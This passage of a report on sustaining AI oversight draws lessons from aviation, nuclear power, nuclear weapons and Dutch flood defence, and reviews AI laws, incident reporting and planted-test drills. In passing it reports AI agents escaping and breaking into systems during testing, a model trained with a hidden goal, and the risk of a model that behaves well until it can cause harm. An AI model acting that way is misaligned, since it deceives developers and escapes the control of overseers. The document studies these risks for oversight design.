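The weapons revision therefore looks more like erosion than learning, mainly because of its timing and direction, though it was mild and Anthropic did not hide it. The evidence would be much clearer if companies published how their current models score against the old threshold whenever they change it.

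## Which institutions have stayed alert for decades, and how?

The first AI safety institutes and the first frontier safety framework date from 2023, so nobody knows how well either would work after 20 quiet years. Airlines, nuclear power stations, bomber bases and dike authorities have all had such periods. Some scholars have argued that certain technologies will eventually have a serious accident, however careful people are.

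### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, came to this view by studying the accident at Three Mile Island. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them, but the combination produced correct yet misleading instrument readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Over half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

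Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. The first was complexity, meaning that parts could affect each other in ways nobody had planned for. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex, but an assembly line is not. The second was tight coupling, meaning that the parts had so little slack between them that a failure could spread before anyone stopped it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought any such system would eventually have an accident. He called these accidents "normal" because the design makes them unavoidable, even if very rare.

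Perrow doubted that trying harder would help. Backup equipment adds more parts that can interact. Tight coupling requires central control, because someone who can see the whole system has to act at once. But complexity requires local control, because only the people near the machinery can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. He thought it might be impossible to have both. He wanted society to abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

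Perrow's theory explains fewer disasters than its fame suggests. Perrow himself attributed the Challenger accident, Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak in India and the Exxon Valdez oil spill to large, avoidable mistakes.

### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that ran a hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its hazards would suggest. The group called these high-reliability organisations. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them.

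*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers that replaced half their officers each year and almost their entire crew about every 40 months. Most organisations would lose the knowledge they need at that rate, but on a carrier the turnover forced nearly everyone to keep teaching and learning. Newcomers also questioned routines that a settled crew might have stopped noticing. Long-serving chief petty officers, who moved between similar ships, preserved much of the knowledge. The researchers thought that stable, unchallenging civilian work was more likely to make people complacent.

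The Navy had also found a partial answer to Perrow's problem of central and local control. A carrier had a steep hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flight operations if he saw danger, and nobody punished him if he was wrong. This system still needed time and money. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, Rochlin and colleagues saw higher risks to the crew and equipment.

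Weick later turned such observations into general advice in *Managing the Unexpected*, written with Kathleen Sutcliffe. They tell managers to treat small errors as signs of weakness elsewhere, to distrust simple explanations, and to let the person with the most expertise take charge in a crisis. They call this a "struggle for alertness", because success makes people overconfident. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of their ideas by the Finnish transport agency Traficom, explains the struggle by quoting the psychologist James Reason, who says people find it hard to stay uneasy about something that has never happened, or that happened long ago to someone else. Staff at Diablo Canyon reminded themselves that they had neither experienced nor worked out every way the plant could fail.

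Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), three engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disagreed with both schools in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, adding backups, when engineers can also remove a hazard or simplify a design. They thought the Berkeley group had chosen easy cases. Air traffic control is safe largely because planners divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which makes it loosely coupled. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. La Porte himself had written that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about their work. Dulac and colleagues concluded that such cases offer little help to an organisation that has goals besides safety and does not fully understand its technology,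 a description that fits a frontier AI company.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the US nuclear arsenal. That choice should have favoured the high-reliability researchers, since the people guarding the weapons had discipline, generous budgets and strong reasons to be careful. In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to examine the Cuban missile crisis, false alarms in the warning system and a bomber crash in Greenland.

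*A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) uses a table from Sagan's book to compare the theories' predictions about these events. High-reliability theory predicts that backups make a system safer and that organisations learn from their mistakes. Perrow's theory predicts that backups often cause accidents and that people hide or misreport what went wrong.

The crash in Greenland shows how a precaution against a false alarm could have caused one. The United States had an early-warning radar at Thule, and the Air Force kept a bomber flying nearby so that its crew could confirm the radar was still there if communications failed. In January 1968 that bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs on board. Sagan pointed out that if it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, just as they would in a Soviet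 attack. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the day after the crash, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

The warning system also had repeated false alarms. In November 1979 operators at the North American air defence headquarters mistook a training tape for a real attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused false warnings that the Soviet Union had launched its missiles. Sagan found that organisations had covered up some of their accidents, which limited what anyone could learn.

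He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. He wanted people who thought nuclear weapons could stay safe indefinitely to prove it, and "not simply refer back to a perfect safety record that never really existed".

Both theories are hard to refute, however. Perrow expected normal accidents to be rare, so a long safe period does not contradict him, and after an accident, defenders of the other theory can reply that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. Individual industries offer a more useful test, because we can see what people did to restore vigilance and how long it lasted.

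### American airlines

Flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Excluding small commuter aircraft, American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person.

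Better engines and instruments account for part of this, but the industry also became good at learning from its failures. In 1975 Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, from the Transportation Department, which contains the FAA. The NTSB can therefore blame the FAA, although it can only recommend changes, which the FAA can refuse.

Confidential reporting began after a crash that another airline could have helped to prevent. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. The crew had reported the incident to United's new anonymous reporting programme. United warned its own pilots and notified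 the FAA, but there was no accepted way to warn pilots at other airlines quickly.

The FAA then created a national reporting system, which it funds. Pilots would hesitate to confess a mistake to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA runs the system and removes the names from the reports. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. By 1996 the system had handled more than 338,000 reports without revealing anyone's identity, and NASA had issued more than 2,500 alerts.

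InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, found that the public database contained only about a fifth of the reports NASA received, partly because NASA's budget limited how many it could study in depth.

The long safe period ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Helicopters there followed a route along the Potomac River that passed beneath the path of landing airliners. Homendy (2026), the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that aircraft and helicopters on two of the local routes had come within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times since January 2018, and within 500 feet 348 times.

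The FAA had these data and did not act on them in time. Its own rules required it to review helicopter routes every year, but it could not produce any record of reviewing this one. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* says that a working group had recommended moving or removing the route after an earlier near miss, but the FAA had done neither. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says that a better warning system could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Before the accident, the NTSB had urged the FAA to require the underlying technology.

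Controllers had also grown used to asking helicopter pilots to look out for airliners themselves. Homendy said that because this had worked so often, a busy controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing. Air traffic control was one of the three organisations the Berkeley group had built its theory on.

One collision in 16 years is still an improvement, and the FAA closed that stretch of the route within two months. But by 2025 the FAA had thousands of warnings and had not studied them properly, which was a different failure from 1974, when the warning had not reached the pilots who needed it. The American record also looks better than it should because it excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed people on foreign airlines in an aircraft the FAA had certified.

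### American reactors

The Three Mile Island accident also had a precursor. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as the operators at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. The Ohio reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the operators closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

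In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants and share such lessons. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies, and it grades what the team finds. It shares the grades among the utilities' chief executives but not with the public, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

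The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because, after Three Mile Island, nuclear power companies believed that one more bad accident could put them all out of business. INPO used this shared fear at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where the federal regulator ordered a shutdown in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. After the shutdown, it took its case to the company's board and to the rest of the industry, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

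American reactors became much more reliable. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. Plants' output rose from less than 60 per cent of their maximum to about 90 per cent. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. Experience and better equipment would have brought some of this improvement without INPO, but nobody can say how much.

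In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the 1977 warning, found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel over several years, leaving a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in high-pressure water. Signs of the leak had been visible. Rust had clogged air filters so quickly that staff changed them every day or two instead of every month, and a photograph from 2000 showed rust streaming down the lid.

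The regulator had come close to finding the hole earlier. In autumn 2001 staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, worried about cracks in similar plants, drafted an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of December. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March, and the two sides agreed on mid-February. The commission's inspector general later found that the commission had made this decision largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the commission had looked less closely at the company because it considered it a good performer. INPO's visiting teams also missed the problem.

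The plant stayed closed for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the regulator. The arrangements created after Three Mile Island had probably made most plants safer, but after 20 years without a serious accident, the company, its peers and its regulator all missed the hole.

### The bomber from Minot

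The United States has had nuclear weapons since 1945 without an accidental nuclear explosion, although the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980. Borrie recounts one from 1961, in which a bomber dropped two bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and only a single low-voltage switch prevented one from exploding. Designers later added stronger safety devices, though the Air Force resisted some of them in the 1970s because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons.

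On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 that was to take them to Louisiana for disposal. Six of the missiles still had nuclear warheads, each up to ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The rules required airmen to check the missiles when taking them out of storage, moving them and loading them, but they skipped the checks or did them carelessly. A member of the flight crew inspected only the wing with the unarmed missiles. The bomber stood overnight without special guards, flew south the next day, and sat for another nine hours before anyone in Louisiana noticed the warheads, which by then had been missing for 36 hours.

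A Pentagon advisory panel led by a retired general, Larry Welch, blamed a long decline in attention since the end of the Cold War. The Air Force had taken its bombers off alert in 1991, and in 1992 it abolished Strategic Air Command, which had run them. Less senior officers then oversaw nuclear work, in units that also had conventional wars to fight, and the work no longer helped anyone's career much. At Minot, staff kept armed and unarmed missiles in the same storage building and had replaced formal tracking with an informal schedule.

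In March 2008 the Air Force discovered that it had also mistakenly sent fuse parts for nuclear missiles to Taiwan two years earlier. That June the defence secretary, Robert Gates, removed the Air Force's civilian head and top general. In 2009 the Air Force put its bombers and long-range missiles under a new Global Strike Command, led by a general whose main job was to look after them.

The new command did not solve the problem for long. In 2014 investigators found that about 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on knowledge tests or knew of others who had. Their commanders had come to expect perfect scores and used them to decide promotions, so an honest mistake could harm a career. Later that year the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, revealed that the three bases responsible for 450 missiles had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads, sending it back and forth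 by courier.

The Air Force had strict rules, military discipline and far more money than any AI safety institute, but it still let standards slip because the work had lost prestige and nothing terrible had happened. The cheating also shows that demanding perfection can lead people to hide small errors that could have revealed weaknesses. Aviation's confidential reporting and the Navy's rule for sailors on the flight deck were meant to prevent this.

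### The Dutch dikes

Weinberg considered the people who maintain Holland's dikes the best example of long vigilance. About a quarter of the Netherlands lies below sea level. Its water boards, some of which date from the thirteenth century, are among the oldest surviving public bodies in Europe. The country had more than 2,500 of them in 1950 and now has 21.

The boards hold their own elections and levy their own taxes, which raise more than €3 billion a year for flood defence, water levels and sewage treatment. A national politician who wants money for schools or the army can't simply take it from the boards. But the boards did not always use this independence well. Small ones in poor districts often could not afford proper dikes, and each tended to look after only its own stretch.

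On the night of 31 January 1953, a storm drove the North Sea over and through the dikes of the south-western Netherlands, killing 1,836 people. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water agency, had been warning since the 1930s that many of the dikes were too low. The government had kept much of his work secret, and after the war it put reconstruction and military defence first.

The government appointed a commission within three weeks. One of its advisers, the mathematician David van Dantzig, treated the height of a dike as a problem of costs and benefits. Each extra metre costs roughly the same and divides the yearly chance of a flood by roughly the same number, so the first metre prevents far more damage than the fifth. The best height is the point where raising the dike slightly would cost as much as the flood damage it would be expected to prevent. The commission recommended that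 defences for the most populous part of the coast should withstand a storm with a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. The state spent the next four decades building dams and barriers across the estuaries.

A 1996 law gave such standards legal force and required regular checks of every major dike. Since 2017 the standards have covered the chance of a flood itself, including one caused by a dike that fails before water reaches the top. By 2050 nobody living behind the main defences should face a yearly risk of more than one in 100,000 of dying in a flood. In 2011 the checks showed that about a third of the main defences did not meet the standard, although there had been no major flood from the sea for 58 years. The government and the water boards now share the cost of strengthening the defences, and a national fund reserves money for the work years in advance.

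The Dutch have had lapses since 1953 too. In early 1995 about 250,000 people left their homes because river dikes looked likely to fail. Residents who wanted to protect the landscape had for years delayed plans to strengthen those dikes. In August 2003 a peat dike gave way at Wilnis after a drought dried it out, a kind of failure few people had been looking for. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development found that Dutch citizens knew little about their flood defences and took their safety for granted.

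### What the successes share

Most of the reforms in these four records followed a disaster or a public embarrassment. The flood of 1953, the crash of TWA Flight 514, Three Mile Island and the flight from Minot each led to new institutions or rules. The Dutch checks are the main exception, because the law requires engineers to look for weak dikes whether or not there has been a flood. The engineers also measure the dikes against a numerical standard, which a politician can't quietly relax.

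Frequent feedback from small failures probably explains much of aviation's success. NASA's reporting system received 2,568 reports in March 1996 alone, and a pilot who misreads a chart and survives has usually made the same mistake as one who dies. Automatic shutdowns at nuclear reactors provided similar lessons. Accidents with nuclear weapons were rarer and mostly secret, and people learned more slowly from them. AI provides some of this feedback, since AI agents already break rules often enough for companies to study how it happens. But much of the evidence stays inside those companies, and minor incidents may reveal little about the worst dangers, such as a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious harm.

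Operators take more care when they suffer from their own accidents. Pilots die with their passengers, members of Dutch water boards live behind their own dikes, and FirstEnergy lost two years of income. American law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* describes a reinsurance company that lacked this incentive. It found it could earn more by trading currencies than by preventing losses, so it cut its property inspectors, and the public had to live with more fires and explosions. AI developers mostly lack the incentive too, since strangers would bear most of the harm if a criminal used a model to attack a hospital. A large enough catastrophe would also kill the developers, but nobody could learn from it. AI companies might still have a stake in each other's safety if they believed that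 one disaster would bring strict rules for all of them.

Stable technology gave these institutions time to learn. Most American reactors have designs from the 1960s and 1970s, the Air Force received its last B-52 in 1962, and dikes are still mainly sand and clay. Stability may not be essential, because carrier crews had to relearn their work when jets and angled flight decks arrived after the Second World War. But Dulac and colleagues point out that such changes came slowly, with only a few major ones in 75 years. AI clearly lacks this stability. Its rapid change may help a little, because people who work with a new model every few months have less time to become bored, which may have happened to the airmen at Minot.

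The water boards have the best protected funding, and INPO can rely on fees from its members. Where funding was less secure, the Navy cut a ship's training and NASA could study only some of its reports in depth. However, Minot shows that a well-funded organisation can still neglect its work. AI oversight has little protected funding. Britain's institute has a generous budget, but ministers can reduce it, and its American counterpart depends on what Congress provides each year. AI companies could easily afford their own safety teams, but executives can cut them at any time.

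### Luck and missing records

Researchers who study disasters tend to find drift everywhere, and research on successes has the opposite selection problem. Roberts acknowledges that most high-reliability research starts with organisations that researchers already believe are reliable. Such research can describe what these organisations do, but cannot show that failed organisations did anything different. Her group also examined only parts of each organisation, such as an aircraft carrier's flight operations, and knew little about how those parts had become so good over many years.

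Organisations that fail also leave fewer records. The Grote Waard, a large area of farmland near Dordrecht, was protected by dikes until a storm flooded it in 1421. Much of it never became dry land again and is now a wetland called the Biesbosch. The oldest Dutch water boards today are those whose land survived. Similarly, sociologists are unlikely to get access to study the methods of a company that goes bankrupt after an accident.

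A long safe period may also be due to luck. After a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases at American plants over 20 years that could have been as deadly. According to *Accidents, Normal*, these releases did not become catastrophes because other necessary conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a crowded neighbourhood. A manager at one of those plants could have pointed to the lack of deaths as proof of good practice.

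A safe record is stronger evidence of safety when there were more chances to fail. American airlines make millions of flights a year, so luck can't plausibly explain almost 16 years without a major crash. We have only one history of the nuclear arsenal to judge from. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 1 per cent every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. The absence of an explosion therefore doesn't show that the yearly risk was much below 1 per cent, although the safety devices and procedures are separate reasons to think it has fallen.

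A quiet decade in AI would be even weaker evidence about catastrophes. If the chance of one were 5 per cent each year, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance of having none in ten years. Unless the yearly risk was very high, people watching for an AI catastrophe could not tell whether they had been vigilant or lucky just because none had happened.

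## Which arrangements could keep AI oversight alert?

Overseers cannot tell from a run of quiet years whether they are still alert, so they need arrangements that work without the reminder of a recent disaster. Other industries have tried several such arrangements, and AI oversight included parts of some of them by December 2026.

### Laws that outlast a government

A legal duty protects oversight when public attention fades, because it stays in force until legislators vote to repeal it. The Dutch dike checks, for example, are required by law. A voluntary scheme has less protection. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that in spring 2026 the White House briefly considered reviewing frontier models before their release, but the order it issued in June allowed companies to decline.

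The EU's AI Act gives overseers the most power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It soon began to use these powers. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office sent both companies formal requests for more information after finding their voluntary accounts of their agents' break-ins insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that full investigations could open in December or January.

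But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers models still being tested. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a model during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents escaped. Parts of the Act have also proved easy to postpone. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months to the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, though it left the duties for frontier models unchanged.

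California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers with revenue of at least $500 million to write a detailed safety framework (MultiState, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York law, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that this kind of law is the right starting point because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. But a company can still rewrite its framework. California requires it only to publish the new version and justify the change, so the law does more to stop companies from breaking their commitments than from weakening them.

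New York's RAISE Act became weaker before it took effect. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* puts the original penalties at $10 million and $30 million. CSIS notes that legislators in both New York and California added, then removed, a requirement to use outside evaluators.

Congress could override all three state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would set national rules on safety frameworks, audits and incident reports and stop states from imposing their own. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would displace. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would also override state laws.

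A national law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced. But a forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that nothing in the FRONTIER Act ties its override of state laws to the new federal duties, so states would still be unable to act if a court struck down those duties. In November three members of the House outlined a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would let states go further than the national rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

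### Who pays the overseer

Voters seldom reward spending on prevention, so one way to protect a safety budget is to charge the industry. Since 1990 American law has required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most or nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus hourly fees for reviews of their applications.

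Fees removed one reason for cutting the commission's budget, which was to save taxpayers' money, but Congress still decides how much the commission may spend. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the budget, threatened to cut it by about a third unless the commission became less adversarial towards the industry. He later described the episode as a success.

Fees also tie the regulator's income to the industry's health. When several reactors closed in the 2010s, the owners of the others objected to paying a larger share of the regulator's costs, and in 2019 Congress capped their annual fees. An AI regulator would have even fewer payers, perhaps half a dozen large developers. Payers may also ask for something in return. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which agreed in exchange to review new drugs by set deadlines.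 In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data.

Taxpayers fund both AISI and CAISSI. Under a different law, the EU charges the largest online platforms a fee for their supervision, but the AI Act as passed in 2024 had no such fee for model developers.

Illinois has chosen a riskier arrangement, in which the developer is the auditor's customer. Large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), starting in 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The FRONTIER Act would also have the largest developers hire their own verifiers, but the government would license the verifiers and report to Congress each year on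 their independence.

An experiment in India suggests how much an auditor's independence matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For about half the plants, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had some measurements repeated. They reported in 2013 that auditors under the old system often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and their plants cut pollution. Barkett and colleagues want AI evaluators to be similarly independent, with funding that does not come from the companies they evaluate and access that does not depend on a developer's cooperation.

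### Reports and investigations

Reporting systems counter structural secrecy by sharing near misses outside the organisation where they happened. Aviation has the best record, but people report only what they recognise as an incident. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospital staff had reported only 14 per cent of the cases in which care harmed a patient. They had not thought most of the others were events they should report.

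The new AI laws also have a weak definition of an incident. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but New York counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents escaped, so a developer might not have to report a similar escape unless it met another part of the definition, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Aviation learned most from events in which nobody was hurt. According to its sponsors' summary, the FRONTIER Act would count loss of control even without an injury.

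New York's law partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From January 2028, a new state office will publish yearly findings from the incident reports, with the companies' names removed. Yearly publication is slow, since a model may be obsolete by the time findings about it appear. Because the office can also issue rules, developers may tell it as little as the law allows. Barkett and colleagues propose an anonymous, no-fault system like the one NASA runs for pilots.

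They also propose an investigation board modelled on the NTSB, which would publish its findings in full. AI has no such board, and the companies largely investigated the escapes of 2026 themselves. Cybersecurity briefly had a similar one, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden's administration set up in 2022. In 2024 the board severely criticized Microsoft's security in a published report. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. It could do this immediately because no statute protected the board.

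### Insiders who object

If managers ignore or hide a warning, an employee may be the only person who can take it elsewhere. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases and the financial regulator 7 per cent. In 82 per cent of the cases where the employee was named, that employee claimed to have lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed. A researcher worried about an AI model may find a case harder to prove, because fraud leaves documents and the researcher may have only a judgement that colleagues dispute.

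Insiders in AI have had reason to be cautious about criticising their employers. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing staff's shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53's whistleblower protections as a way to get early warnings from the companies closest to the frontier. They mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer on a product team who noticed something odd would have to rely on more general laws. Illinois protects whistleblowers and creates confidential channels for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. CSIS found no such protection in the RAISE Act. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI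 Act.

Proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers in the United States weakened during 2026. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan included such protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill the two introduced a month later for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation.

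Protecting people who raise warnings also achieves little if nobody acts on what they say. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, told American regulators for years that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, but it collapsed only in 2008.

Companies can reduce the need for whistleblowers by taking safety staff out of the product chain of command. This counters production pressure, because the people who judge the danger don't answer to the people with the deadline. The US Navy separated these roles after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Under its SUBSAFE programme, engineers outside a project decide which options are technically acceptable, and the manager responsible for cost and schedule can choose only among those. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, in 1968, which it had not certified under the programme.

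Better submarines probably explain part of the improvement, and even SUBSAFE had a long lapse. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified test results for steel that went into Navy submarines. The paperwork was in order, so the inspectors who read it found nothing wrong.

Some AI companies have given a few people some independence. Since 2024, a committee of OpenAI's directors has had the power to delay a release, but directors depend on staff to tell them when to use it. Barkett and colleagues would require managers to answer each safety objection in writing, and would send the objection up a different reporting chain from the one under pressure to release. They also recommend a pre-mortem before a release, in which staff imagine that it has ended in disaster and work out how that could have happened.

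### More than one overseer

It is harder for one minister, legislature or company to silence several overseers when they have separate budgets. Different overseers also judge differently. American banks with a state charter alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, so the two can be compared on the same banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, so a bank with only a state examiner would have looked healthier.

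The schedule was important because the banks could not choose who came next. By contrast, the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status in 2007 and so moved to a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency. A second overseer can also make the first one lazy. Sagan argues that guards relax when they know others are on duty, as may have happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

AI had more overseers at the end of 2026 than ever before. The EU, Britain, the US government and three states each fund their own, and METR is a private one. But nearly all of them learn about a model from its developer, so they could all miss whatever the developer missed. The White House also showed in September that one government can cut off another's access. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Commerce Secretary could order a federal restriction on a model because of an imminent catastrophe, so no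 other federal official could act on those grounds if the Secretary was complacent.

### Drills and planted tests

The X-ray experiments showed that people who rarely find anything search less carefully, and a planted test gives them something to find. At many airports, software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the object was not there. Supervisors also get a count of hits and misses, which real bombs are too rare to provide.

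In a 2007 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe's group, short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept volunteers finding targets after these became rare again. The practice made them more willing to report something suspicious but did not sharpen their eyesight. It therefore also means more false alarms, which an organisation has to be willing to accept.

Undercover tests of airport security have been less encouraging. American screeners missed 13 per cent of the dangerous objects that government agents tried to carry through checkpoints in 1978, and 20 per cent in 1987. In 2015 ABC News reported that agents had got mock weapons and explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts. The later tests were probably harder, so the figures do not show that screening got worse. The government responded to the 2015 results with new training, but two years later screeners were reportedly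 still failing about 80 per cent of the time.

Frequent testing may help more. According to results that USA Today published in 2007, airport screeners missed about 75 per cent of fake bombs in Los Angeles, 60 per cent in Chicago and 20 per cent in San Francisco, where supervisors tested them constantly. San Francisco also used a private contractor, so testing may not explain the whole difference. Managers also have a motive to defeat a test when their reputations depend on it. A few years before these results, staff at the San Francisco airport had tracked undercover testers on security cameras and warned the screening teams.

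Research on fake phishing emails gives another reason for modest hopes about planted tests. In a 2025 study of about 19,500 employees at a Californian hospital system, the failure rates of employees trained with such emails and those who were not differed by less than two percentage points. Planted tests measure vigilance well, but they improve it mainly when people encounter them often and learn the result immediately.

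In 2025 Anthropic tried something similar with AI, training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, failed. But the teams knew there was something to find, so the exercise tested their skill more than their alertness. A company could test alertness by secretly adding fake records of sabotage to the logs its staff review every day.

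A drill could also test whether anyone acts. A few trusted people might create a convincing but false evaluation result, send it through the normal channels, and see whether it reaches someone with authority and whether that person delays the release. An institute could run such drills at companies, and a legislature could have someone run them at the institute. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them.

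Too many drills can make people doubt real alarms. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers told the military about a hijacked aircraft, the military first asked whether this was real or an exercise. Whoever runs the drills therefore needs a quick way to confirm that an alarm is not part of one.

### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a rule that requires someone to take a specific action when a measurement reaches a set level. People choose the level and the action while they are calm, before a product worth billions is waiting for approval, so the response should not depend on how alarmed anyone feels at the time. Triggers are meant to counter fading attention and the habit of explaining away each new anomaly.

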